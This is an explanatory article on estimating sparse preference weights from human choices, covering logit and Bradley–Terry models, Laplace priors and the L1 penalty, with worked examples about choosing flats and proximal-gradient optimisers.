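# Inferring sparse preference weights from human choices

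## What does it mean to infer sparse preference weights from choices?

Inferring preference weights means estimating, from people's choices, how much each property of the options mattered to them. Psychologists took up the problem in the 1920s and economists in the 1960s and 1970s. AI developers now face it when they train a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The sparse version assumes that most of the measured properties made no difference to the choice.

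Suppose a person is choosing between three flats that differ in rent, commuting time, light, floor and a dozen other attributes, from the age of the boiler to the colour of the front door. If the person takes flat A, which is cheap, bright and close to work, we can't tell from this choice alone which advantage drove it, because any of them would explain it. Many choices among many flats can help us separate the effects of these advantages, since some cheap flats are dark and some bright ones are far from work.

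A *feature* is a measured property of an option, such as rent. Each option has a list of d features, written x, and each feature has a *preference weight*, written θ, a number by which it raises or lowers the option's *utility*. Utility is the score that the model gives the option, here just a weighted sum:

u = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d, or θ·x for short.

Suppose rent (in hundreds of euros a month) and commuting time (in tens of minutes) each have a weight of −1, and every other weight is zero. Flat A costs €900 and is 30 minutes from work, so its utility is −9 − 3 = −12. Flat B, at €800 and 50 minutes, has a utility of −13, and Flat C, at €1,100 and 30 minutes, has a utility of −14. The weights also imply that this person would pay up to €100 more a month to save ten minutes on each commute.

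Weights are *sparse* when only k of the d entries are non-zero and k is much smaller than d. The features with non-zero weights form the *support*. In the example, k is 2 and d is about 16. Recovering the weights requires identifying rent and commute as the support and estimating how much each one counts.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

People don't always choose consistently. The same person may choose flat B one day but not another, depending on whether a long train ride seems bearable, and two people with the same broad tastes may choose differently because of something nobody measured. A *random utility model* allows for this by adding a random term ε to each option's utility and assuming that the person chooses the option with the highest total. In the *logit model*, the random terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a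 longer right tail. The probability that a draw is at or below e is exp(−exp(−e)).

The choice probabilities follow in a few steps. Fix option i's total, utility plus noise, at some value t. A rival j stays below t with probability exp(−exp(uⱼ − t)). The draws are independent, so the probabilities for all the rivals multiply. Multiply that product by the density of option i's own total at t, which is exp(uᵢ − t) · exp(−exp(uᵢ − t)), and the result is exp(uᵢ) · exp(−t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)), where S is the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all the options, i included. Integrating over every possible t leaves exp(uᵢ)/S:

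P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

So the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For the three flats, adding 14 to every utility turns −12, −13 and −14 into 2, 1 and 0 without changing the probabilities, because the common factor cancels. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the person picks flat A with probability 0.67, flat B with 0.24 and flat C with 0.09. Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that only differences in utility matter. Koyejo also notes that choice modellers' "utility" is what reinforcement learning researchers call "reward".

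The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the 2000 economics prize, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, gives a fuller version of the formula, in which a scale factor multiplies every utility. The factor shrinks as the noise grows. Doubling it raises flat A's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and halving it lowers the probability to 0.51. As the factor goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best flat approaches 1. Modellers commonly set the factor to one, so the estimated weights include its effect. A large weight may therefore reflect a strong preference or just low noise in the person's choices.

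With two options the formula shrinks to a function of the difference between their features:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·(x₁ − x₂)))

If the choice is only between flat A and flat B, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. This two-option case is the *Bradley–Terry model* with features. The original version has no features. It gives each item a positive strength π, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability π₁/(π₁ + π₂). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, the statistician A. Springall later made the logarithm of the strength a weighted sum of measured variables. That log-strength is the utility defined above.

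The Gumbel curve is partly a choice of convenience. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also relays a psychological argument for it from Thompson and Singh, in which a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, the noise approaches a normal distribution, which gives the rival Thurstone–Mosteller model. If it is the largest of them, the noise approaches an extreme-value distribution, of which the Gumbel is the best-known case, and the Bradley–Terry formula follows. The two fitted models usually come out very similar, so in practice it matters little which account is true.

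Turning this around to estimate θ takes a *log-likelihood*. For any candidate weights the model gives a probability to each of the n choices that people made. Multiply those probabilities, take the logarithm, and the result is

ℓ(θ) = the sum over the n choices of [ θ·x(chosen) − log Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ) ],

where j runs over the options on offer in that choice. If the person takes flat A, the weights in the example earn log 0.67, about −0.41. Had the person taken flat C, they would have earned −2.41. The *maximum likelihood* estimate is the θ with the highest total. When every choice is between two options, it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between their features.

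Training a reward model, which scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them, is the same problem. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) take the options to be two answers to a prompt and the reward to be a weighted sum of features, which are typically the output of a language model with its last layer removed. They treat the features as fixed for simplicity, though in practice developers may train them too.

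Koyejo's slides distinguish *revealed* preferences, inferred from real decisions, from *stated* preferences, expressed under experimental conditions. A signed lease is better evidence than a survey answer, but a tenant signs very few leases, and the flats on the market may never include a cheap bright one. In a survey, the same person can compare forty pairs of invented flats. Most machine-learning work instead pools many people's choices and fits one set of weights to all of them, which is convenient but assumes that people are very alike.

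### Where the model came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a theory of noisy comparison in 1927. A year later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players. His model drew little attention, and it was later named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom, without assuming a noise distribution. Luce's choice axiom is that the ratio between two options' choice probabilities stays the same when other options are removed from the menu. Suppose a person picks flat A from the full listings with probability 0.3 and flat B with probability 0.1. From a shortlist of just those two, the axiom requires the person to pick A with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, which keeps the ratio at three to one. Hamilton and colleagues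 give a short proof that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option has a positive strength and people choose in proportion to strength. The strengths are the probabilities of choice from the full menu, up to a common multiplier.

The odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, a property choice modellers call *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. In the worked example, the odds of A over B are 2.72 to 1 whether or not flat C is on the list. The property also restricts data on pairs. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one.

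This is a strong assumption, and the economist Gerard Debreu objected to it as early as 1960. Rodríguez uses the standard counterexample of a train, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of all commuters take the train and half take the red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. The odds of train against red bus must stay at one to one, so the logit model predicts that a third of commuters will take each vehicle. We would expect the train to keep its half. Two near-identical flats in the same building would cause the same problem. But the assumption makes estimation much easier, because a modeller can estimate the parameters for two options using only the people who chose one of them.

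Daniel McFadden tied the formula to economic theory in work published in 1974, and changed what the randomness means. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychologists treated choice as intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and used the random term to represent what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. The algebra is the same under both views, but the weights mean slightly different things, because the psychologists considered noise part of the person, while McFadden's noise would shrink if somebody measured more features.

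McFadden also made the utilities depend on measured features such as cost and travel time, so that a model could score an option nobody had ever chosen. His team tested this on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, while it was still under construction. Official forecasts were that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before it opened, fitted the model and forecast 6.3 percent; the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. The result greatly improved the model's reputation, but McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly "for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses. This matters to anyone who wants the weights themselves, because a forecast can be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point even when some of the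 estimates behind it are well off.

Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2010), in *Sparse Choice Models*, list the Luce model, the Plackett model, the conditional logit and the multinomial logit as names that different fields use for this formula.

### Why plain maximum likelihood fails when features are many

Maximum likelihood works well with three features and a thousand choices, but it becomes less reliable as the number of features d grows relative to the number of choices n. Suppose each choice is between two options, and let z be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. If there are at least as many features as choices, and no difference vector z is a linear combination of the others, then some weights θ make θ·z equal to 1 for every observed choice. Scaling up those weights pushes the model's probability of each observed choice towards 1, so no finite weights maximise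 the likelihood. This happens even if the person chose by tossing a coin, in which case the fitted weights match every observed choice but predict new choices no better than chance.

The maximum likelihood estimate may not exist even when there are more choices than features. Candès and Sur (2018) proved in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that, in large logistic regressions with normally distributed features, the estimate almost surely does not exist when the ratio of features to observations is above a sharp threshold. The threshold depends on the overall size of the true weights.

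Even below the boundary, where an estimate exists, it can mislead. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 yes-or-no outcomes with 800 features, or five outcomes per feature, a ratio students often learn to regard as reasonably safe. In one run, a quarter of the true weights had magnitude 10 and the rest were zero, and the fitted weights were systematically too large in magnitude. In another, with true weights scattered around 3, the weights were inflated by a factor of about 1.5 in both theory and simulation. Inflated weights make predictions overconfident, so outcomes that were uncertain got fitted probabilities close to 0 or 1.

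Errors in the weights of irrelevant features matter more for finding the support. Maximum likelihood almost never returns a weight of exactly zero, so an analyst who wants to discard features has to use significance tests. In a run where half of the 800 true weights were zero, the estimates of those zero weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while classical theory predicts 2.66. As a result, a test at the 5 percent level wrongly flagged 10.8 percent of the irrelevant features, or about 43 of 400 where the analyst would expect 20. A stricter threshold makes the mismatch worse in relative terms, since a test at the 0.1 percent level flagged 0.63 percent. The features in this run were also independent, whereas those of real flats are correlated. For example, central flats tend to be expensive, and high floors tend to be bright.

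Yao and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the estimated utility difference between two options. By that measure, the general error rate of maximum likelihood is of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of choices. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of choices needed for the same accuracy, which is expensive for a reward model with thousands of features and paid human annotators.

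### Why expect only a few weights to matter

Sparsity would help because there would be far fewer weights to estimate accurately. Yao and colleagues motivate it with plausible examples from common experience, not measurements. A person buying a smartphone may decide on price, camera quality and interface, and hardly care where it was made. A reader's taste in articles may depend on a few key words. Choice researchers have gathered direct evidence on whether people ignore features, and it is more mixed than the smartphone example implies.

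Sparsity also depends on how the features are written down. Suppose that only rent matters, with a weight of −1, and replace rent and commute with their sum and their difference. Rent is half the sum plus half the difference, so the same preferences now take two weights of −½ instead of one weight of −1, and every choice probability stays the same. This matters little for rent and commuting time, because nobody would record flats that way. But it is a serious reason to doubt sparsity when the features are the output of a language model, whose individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a person would name.

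Even where the sparsity assumption is right, using it directly is hard when there are many features. The obvious method is to fit every possible subset of k features and keep the best. With 16 features and a support of two, this takes 120 fits, which a laptop handles easily. With 1,000 features and a support of ten, it takes about 2.6 × 10²³. The Laplace prior, which treats each weight as probably at or near zero before any choices are observed, offers a way to look for the support without trying every subset.

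### Other things called "sparse"

The word has several other uses in work on choice, and a method built for one of them may be useless for another.

Farias and colleagues call a population sparse if a small number of rankings can describe it. Their choice model has no features or weights. It is a distribution over all the orders in which people might rank N options, which for ten flats means 3,628,800 possible rankings. They start with the share of people who put each flat in each position and look for the fewest rankings that reproduce those shares. For ten flats, 82 rankings are always enough for an exact match, and an approximate match can take far fewer as N grows. A population can have sparse weights without any sparsity of this kind. In a logit population that cares only about rent, all 3,628,800 rankings have positive probability.

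Comparison data are sparse when most pairs of items are never compared. A hundred flats make 4,950 pairs, and no survey is likely to cover them all. The original Bradley–Terry model can still be fitted if the data meet a condition that Hamilton and colleagues quote from the mathematician L. R. Ford: however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Otherwise at least one estimated strength diverges to infinity. Using features eases the shortage of data, because a comparison between two flats gives information about the weight on rent, and so about every other flat. Comparisons per flat can be few whether a few features matter or many do.

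Finally, an option's feature list may consist mostly of zeros. If an article's features record which words from a large vocabulary occur in it, nearly all of them are zero. Yao and colleagues describe the weights in such a case as naturally sparse, which follows from their assumption about key words, not from the zeros in the list. An article contains the same small part of the vocabulary whether its reader cares about five words or five thousand. The zeros do limit the evidence, since a rare word appears in few comparisons and the choices therefore provide little evidence about its weight.

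## How does a Laplace prior set some weights to exactly zero?

A *prior* is a probability distribution that an analyst puts on the weights before seeing any choices. By Bayes' theorem, the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the choices, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the weight vector θ that maximizes the posterior. With a Laplace prior, some entries of that estimate come out exactly zero, without any significance tests or a search through subsets of features.

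### From the prior to the penalty

The Laplace density for a single weight is

p(θⱼ) = (1/2b) · exp(−|θⱼ|/b).

The graph of a Laplace prior is two exponential curves back to back, meeting in a sharp peak at zero. The parameter b sets the width. With b = 0.25, half the probability lies within 0.17 of zero, and the probability of a weight above 1 or below -1 is about 2 percent.

If the prior treats the d weights as independent, their densities multiply, and the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times that product. Taking logarithms doesn't move the peak, and it turns the product into a sum:

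log posterior = ℓ(θ) − (1/b) · Σⱼ |θⱼ| + constant.

The constant absorbs the factors 1/2b and the normalising term in Bayes' theorem, since neither depends on θ. Now flip the sign and write λ for 1/b. The MAP estimate is the θ that minimises

−ℓ(θ) + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

The second term is the *L1 penalty*. A narrow prior (small b) means a large λ and a heavy penalty.

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method for linear regression and noted its link to the Laplace prior. His version caps the sum of the absolute weights at t and finds the best fit under that cap, which is equivalent, with a lower t corresponding to a higher λ. He also tried it on logistic regression. Genkin, Lewis and Madigan (2007), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Logistic Regression for Text Categorization*, used a Laplace prior to classify documents, a task in which maximum likelihood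 often fails. *What is in the model?* (2025) gives the same objective as above for logistic regression, summing the log-likelihood over observations. Yao and colleagues average over the n choices instead, so a λ of 4 with 20 choices corresponds to 0.2 in their convention.

The objective is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Each choice contributes log Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ) − θ·x(chosen) to −ℓ. The second term is linear in θ. The first is convex because its second derivative along any direction v is the variance of v·x across the options on offer, under the model's choice probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. The absolute value function is convex too, and sums of convex functions are convex. *Graph-Based Methods for Discrete Choice* (2022) relies on the same property of the logit likelihood to add a different penalty, which pulls together the preferences of people who are neighbours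 in a network.

The penalty also prevents the infinite weights that maximum likelihood can produce. The term −ℓ is never negative, and the penalty grows without limit as the weights do, so their sum is minimized at finite weights.

### When a weight is zero

Take one feature j and ask how fast the log-likelihood rises as its weight increases. Differentiating ℓ gives

gⱼ = the sum over the n choices of [ xⱼ(chosen) − Σᵢ P(i)·xᵢⱼ ].

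Here g is the total amount of feature j in the options the person chose, minus the total the model predicts. If the floor numbers of the chosen flats add up to 203 and the model predicts 200 with its current weights, then g for the floor feature is 3.

Suppose θⱼ is at zero and we nudge it up by a tiny amount ε. The term −ℓ changes by −gⱼε and the penalty grows by λε, so the objective changes by (λ − gⱼ)ε. If we nudge it down instead, the objective changes by (λ + gⱼ)ε. Neither nudge lowers the objective as long as gⱼ lies between −λ and λ. At the MAP estimate, therefore:

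- if θⱼ = 0, then |gⱼ| ≤ λ;
- if θⱼ > 0, then gⱼ = λ, and if θⱼ < 0, then gⱼ = −λ.

So λ is the surplus a feature must have before it gets any weight. In the floors example, a surplus of 3 is not enough when λ is 4.

A feature's surplus depends on the other features' weights, because the model's predictions depend on them. Suppose the bright flats in a sample are also cheap. While rent has zero weight, the person chooses more bright flats than the model predicts, and the surplus for brightness may pass the threshold. Once rent has its proper weight, most of that surplus may disappear. If λ is larger than every feature's surplus at θ = 0, all the weights are zero. *Sparse Regularization in Marketing and Economics* (Feng, Polson and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding rule for linear regression.

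### Twenty choices

Suppose a person sees 20 pairs of flats. The two flats in each pair are identical except that one has a balcony, and the person picks the one with the balcony m times. There is a single weight, θ, and the probability of picking the balcony is σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), the *logistic function*. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = m · log σ(θ) + (20 − m) · log(1 − σ(θ)),

and its derivative is g = m − 20σ(θ), the number of balconies chosen minus the number expected. At θ = 0 the model expects 10, so the estimate is zero if |m − 10| ≤ λ. For larger m, setting m − 20σ(θ) equal to λ gives

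σ(θ) = (m − λ)/20, or θ = log[(m − λ)/(20 − m + λ)].

If the person takes the balcony 13 times, the unpenalised estimate is log(13/7), or 0.62. With λ = 1 it is log(12/8), or 0.41. With λ = 4 the estimate is 0, because the surplus of 3 is less than λ. If the person takes the balcony 18 times, the surplus of 8 exceeds λ = 4, so the estimate is log(14/6), or 0.85, compared with 2.20 without a penalty.

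The last column of the table uses a Gaussian prior with the same variance as the Laplace prior at λ = 4.

| Balcony chosen, of 20 | No penalty | Laplace, λ = 1 | Laplace, λ = 4 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 20 | infinite | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

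If a person doesn't care about balconies and chooses as if by tossing a coin, m lies between 6 and 14 about 96 percent of the time, so λ = 4 nearly always gives the correct estimate of zero. With λ = 1, that happens only half the time. But for a person who does care, with a true weight of 0.62 and so a 0.65 probability of picking the balcony, m also lies between 6 and 14 about 75 percent of the time, and λ = 4 wrongly gives zero. A zero from 20 choices is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter to somebody, because it may matter moderately and the person may not have made enough choices to show it.

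### Why a Gaussian prior doesn't do this

A Gaussian prior with variance s² has a log-density of −θ²/(2s²) plus a constant, so the penalty is a sum of squared weights, as in *ridge regression*. The slope of this penalty is θ/s², which is zero at θ = 0, so any surplus moves the estimate away from zero. In the balcony example, the estimate solves m − 20σ(θ) = θ/s², and θ = 0 is a solution only when m is exactly 10. The slope of the Laplace penalty stays at λ however close the weight comes to zero, so a small surplus leaves the estimate at zero.

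The Gaussian penalty pulls a weight toward zero more strongly as the weight grows, while the Laplace penalty pulls equally hard at any size. This is why the Gaussian estimate in the table is larger than the Laplace estimate at 13 choices but smaller at 18.

Tibshirani explains the zeros with a picture for two weights. The pairs that satisfy |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ t form a square standing on one corner, with its corners on the axes, where one weight is zero. The curves of equal fit are ellipses around the unpenalised estimate. The penalised estimate is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square, which is often a corner. The squared penalty replaces the square with a disc, which has no corners, so the point of contact almost never falls on an axis.

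The zeros from a Laplace prior improve the estimates when a person cares about only a few features, and make them worse when the person cares a little about everything. In one of Tibshirani's linear regression simulations, with 20 observations and eight features, one feature had a coefficient of 5 and the other seven had coefficients of zero. The median squared error was 0.89 for the lasso (with the penalty set by testing on held-out data), 3.53 for ridge regression and 2.89 for plain least squares. When he gave all eight features a coefficient of 0.85, the median squared error was 5.30 for the lasso and 2.30 for ridge regression.

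### Large weights shrink too

The penalty also shrinks the weights of features that pass the threshold. In the balcony example, it works as if λ of the 20 choices had gone the other way, so somebody who took the balcony 18 times gets the weight of somebody who took it 14 times. The predicted probability of choosing a balcony falls from 0.90 to 0.70. This may be tolerable for a forecast, but it distorts estimates of how much rent a balcony is worth to this person, unless the weight on rent shrinks in the same proportion.

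A common remedy is to *refit*. The analyst uses the L1 penalty only to choose the features, then estimates their weights by plain maximum likelihood. With m = 18 and λ = 4, the first step keeps the balcony and the second restores its weight to 2.20.

Refitting can make the conclusion depend on a single choice. When the number of balcony choices rises from 14 to 15, the penalised estimate moves from 0 to 0.20, but the refitted one jumps from 0 to 1.10. Refitted weights also tend to be too large, because a feature is more likely to pass the threshold when chance has inflated its surplus. At λ = 4, the person with a true weight of 0.62 passes only by choosing the balcony 15 or more times (ignoring the tiny chance of 5 or fewer), and the refitted weight is then at least 1.10, nearly twice the true value. At m = 20, the refitted weight is infinite, as it is without the penalty. Analysts who care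 about the sizes of the weights should probably refit on choices they did not use for selection, if they have enough.

### The units of each feature matter

Suppose one flat in each pair is ten minutes closer to work, instead of having a balcony, and the person picks the closer flat 13 times out of 20. If the analyst records the saving in tens of minutes, the difference is 1, the surplus is 3 and λ = 4 sets the weight to zero. If the analyst records it in minutes, the difference is 10 and the surplus is 30. With the same choices and the same λ, the weight is no longer zero, and the ten-minute saving adds 0.53 to the utility.

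Changing a feature's units doesn't change the likelihood if its weight is rescaled to match. A weight per minute that is a tenth of the weight per ten minutes gives the same choice probabilities. But the penalty grows with the weight's absolute value, so the smaller weight is penalized less. If rent were measured in euros instead of hundreds of euros, its weight would be a hundred times smaller and barely penalized.

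The usual solution is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all features vary by the same amount. Tibshirani did this with his predictors. In a logit model, only the division matters, because choice probabilities depend on differences between options and subtracting the mean leaves those unchanged. After fitting, the analyst divides each weight by the same standard deviation to express it per euro or per minute again.

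Standardising removes the arbitrary choice of units, but it assumes that a typical difference in one feature is as likely to matter as a typical difference in any other. The size of a typical difference depends on which flats are listed. If a landlord adds a few very expensive flats, the standard deviation of rent rises, and the same weight per euro incurs a larger penalty, although nobody's tastes have changed.

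Features can be scaled in ways other than standardising, and the choice can change which ones get nonzero weights. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted the lasso to four real data sets, once after standardising and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. The two methods led the lasso to select different features. On one data set, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other method.

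They also found that, in linear regression with uncorrelated features, standardising yes-or-no features biases the estimates against rare ones. If a share q of the observations has the feature, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is small when the feature is rare. In the noise-free case, standardising leaves the surplus proportional to the effect times √(q(1 − q)). To keep a nonzero weight, a feature that 5 percent of flats have therefore needs an effect 2.3 times as large as one that half of them have. Dividing by the variance q(1 − q) instead removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier. An analyst who standardises and then reports that people ignore rare amenities should check whether the scaling produced the result.

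The noise level has a similar effect, and standardising does not correct it. Noisier choices lead to smaller fitted weights, so if two people have the same tastes, the less consistent one will tend to get more zero weights and may appear to attend to fewer features.

### The zero belongs to the mode alone

When a weight is estimated as exactly zero, the posterior has its highest point there. This doesn't mean the weight is probably zero. The Laplace prior is a continuous distribution, so it gives any single value, including zero, a probability of zero, and no amount of data can change that.

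In the balcony example with m = 13 and λ = 4, the MAP estimate, which is the *mode* or highest point of the posterior, is 0. Integrating the same posterior numerically gives a mean of 0.19, a median of 0.15, and a 0.76 probability that the weight is positive.

Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, worked out the full posterior for linear regression. They wrote the Laplace distribution as a Gaussian with random variance, which let them sample from the posterior efficiently. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors, the posterior medians were close to the lasso estimates, but none was exactly zero. Their method also gives an interval for every weight, and all the lasso estimates lay inside these intervals. The intervals are useful because the mode alone comes with no measure of uncertainty. Tibshirani's approximate formula for the standard error gives zero for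 any feature whose estimated weight is zero, which would imply that the weight is known with certainty.

The difference is easier to see with more features. *Regularization*, a chapter in an online textbook of Bayesian econometrics, has a simulated example with 500 observations and 100 features, of which 90 have no effect. The posterior mean is non-zero for all 90, ranging from −0.10 to 0.15. To select features, an analyst needs a further rule, such as keeping those whose 95 percent interval excludes zero. Here that rule keeps nine of the ten real features and one of the 90 irrelevant ones.

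With very many features, the full posterior can be much worse than its mode. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) studies the simplest case, in which each weight has one noisy measurement. It sets λ to a level at which the mode is known to be nearly as accurate as any estimator can be, then proves that when all the true weights are zero, the posterior puts almost no probability near the truth. In a typical draw from the posterior, each irrelevant weight is slightly off zero, and over thousands of weights these small errors add up. The paper calls the full posterior "a useless object" for this reason. λ must be large to push the irrelevant weights to zero, but moderate to allow the relevant ones to be big. The corner at zero lets the mode set irrelevant weights to exactly zero even when λ is moderate, but it doesn't make them zero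 in typical draws. A prior that gives exact zero a positive probability avoids this conflict.

These results make it hard to defend the Laplace prior as a description of anyone's beliefs about preferences. A person who believed it would expect every feature to matter at least slightly. According to *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), the lasso isn't a good way to estimate weights even when they follow a Laplace distribution. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) adds that using a penalty doesn't require believing the matching prior, because the same estimate can also be the posterior mean under a quite different prior. It seems better to treat the Laplace prior as a way to get a convex problem with zeros in its solution, and to judge it by how well it recovers the weights.

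Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have disagreed about which summary of the posterior to use. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treated an expert's actions as evidence about the expert's rewards. They assumed that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, much as in the logit model. They suggested a Laplace or Gaussian prior for problems in which most situations carry a negligible reward. They also proved that an earlier method by Ng and Russell amounts to computing the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, provided that the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known. Yet they preferred the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, because the posterior in their problem typically has several peaks and the highest one may not be representative.

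Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for using the posterior mode instead of the mean. The mean averages over many reward functions, including some that contradict the observed behaviour, so it can contradict that behaviour too. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five positions, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and the expert always tries to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean implied that the agent should stay at the left end once there, while the mode implied the correct behaviour at every position.

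The objection about several peaks doesn't apply to the logit model with a weighted sum of features, since the convexity shown above means that its posterior can't have separate peaks. The choice between the posterior mode and mean therefore depends on the purpose of the estimate. An analyst who wants a short list of features needs the mode, or an explicit rule for discarding small weights. For predicting how much better one flat is than another, the mean is preferable when the prior is reasonable. Utility is linear in the weights, so the mean weights give the mean utility difference, which has the smallest expected squared error.

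## Which optimiser should compute the estimate?

In practice, the choice of optimiser affects both speed and which weights come out as zero. The objective is convex, so every optimiser that reaches its minimum gets the same fit. But the L1 penalty has a kink at zero, where most of the weights should end up, and general-purpose optimisers assume that the objective has no kinks. For choices between two options and up to a few thousand features, coordinate descent is probably the best default. Proximal gradient methods are easier to write from scratch, and some quasi-Newton methods can handle far more features.

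### What goes wrong at zero

In the earlier example, the person chose the balcony 13 times out of 20, λ was 4, and the correct estimate was 0. The slope of the objective −ℓ(θ) + 4|θ| is −3 − 4 = −7 just to the left of zero and −3 + 4 = 1 just to the right. An optimiser that looks for a point where the slope is zero won't find one, because the slope jumps from −7 to 1 there.

*Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the weight downhill by the slope times a step size α. On a function with kinks, it is called *subgradient descent*. With α = 0.1 and a starting weight of θ = 0.05, the slope is 1.25, so the first step goes to −0.075. The slope there is −7.37, so the second step goes to 0.66. The next three steps go to 0.24, 0.02 and −0.09, and the sixth returns to 0.66. The weight repeats this cycle for as long as the program runs. *Gradient Descent Methods for Regularized Optimization* (Nikolovski,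 Stojkovska and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of oscillation as the reason that plain gradient descent is poorly suited to L1 problems.

Reducing the step size α makes the loop smaller but doesn't remove it. The weight moves left by about α at a time, overshoots zero, and jumps back by about 7α. If α shrinks during the run, the weight converges to zero, but slowly, and it will almost never be exactly zero when the run stops.

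Starting at the right answer, 0, doesn't help either. Most software treats the slope of |θ| at zero as 0, which leaves only the likelihood's slope of −3. The first step therefore moves θ from 0 to 0.3, and the objective rises from 13.86 to 14.39.

*BFGS*, a quasi-Newton method, estimates the objective's curvature from how the slope changes between steps, and uses the estimate to choose the next step. The true curvature in the example is about 5. But if a step goes from 0.05 to −0.05, the slope changes by 8.5 over a distance of 0.1, which implies a curvature of 85. For a step from 0.001 to −0.001, the implied curvature is about 4,000. The estimate gets worse as the weight approaches zero, and the method may stall or stop with an error. BFGS often gets close to the minimum anyway, but the weight it returns is then near zero rather than exactly zero. SLSQP, the SciPy routine that Yao and colleagues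 used on simulated choices, also assumes a smooth objective and can have the same trouble if it is given the penalty unmodified.

The analyst ends up with weights such as 0.003 and −0.0004, and has to pick a cut-off below which to call them zero. No cut-off is right in every case. In the balcony example, 0.003 is the correct estimate when λ = 2.985, but when λ = 4 the correct estimate is zero and the optimiser has not yet reached it.

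### Proximal gradient: ISTA and FISTA

A *proximal gradient* method deals with the two parts of the objective separately. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the log-likelihood, which is smooth, and then applies the penalty exactly. With gⱼ as the surplus of feature j (the amount in the chosen options minus the amount the model predicts), the update is

θⱼ ← S(θⱼ + αgⱼ, αλ).

S is *soft-thresholding*. It moves a number v towards zero by t, and sets it to zero if it would cross zero: S(v, t) = sign(v) · max(|v| − t, 0).

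In the example, the surplus at θ = 0.05 is 2.75, so the gradient step moves the weight to 0.325. This is below the threshold of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so soft-thresholding sets the weight to 0. At 0 the surplus is 3, so the next gradient step moves the weight to 0.3, and soft-thresholding returns it to 0, where it stays.

Soft-thresholding comes from a small minimisation problem. Let v be the result of the gradient step. The method picks the new weight y to minimise

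(y − v)²/(2α) + λ|y|,

which trades off staying near v against the penalty. For positive y, the slope is (y − v)/α + λ, and setting it to zero gives y = v − αλ. This is a valid solution only if v is greater than αλ. The negative side mirrors it, and for any v between −αλ and αλ the minimum is at y = 0. Subgradient descent uses the penalty's slope at the point it is leaving, whereas the proximal step takes account of the penalty at the point where it lands, so it can stop at the kink.

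The step size α affects how quickly the method reaches the estimate, but not the estimate itself. A weight at zero stays there if α|gⱼ| ≤ αλ, and α cancels, which leaves the optimality condition |gⱼ| ≤ λ. The method is guaranteed to converge if α is at most 1/L, where L is the largest curvature that −ℓ can have in any direction. For choices between pairs, the curvature along a single weight is at most a quarter of the sum of squared feature differences. In the balcony example that is 20/4 = 5, so α can be as large as 0.2. For the person who took the balcony 18 times, the first four steps from zero with α = 0.1 give weights of 0.40, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.77, on the way to 0.85. With α = 0.2, the first two steps give 0.80 and 0.84.

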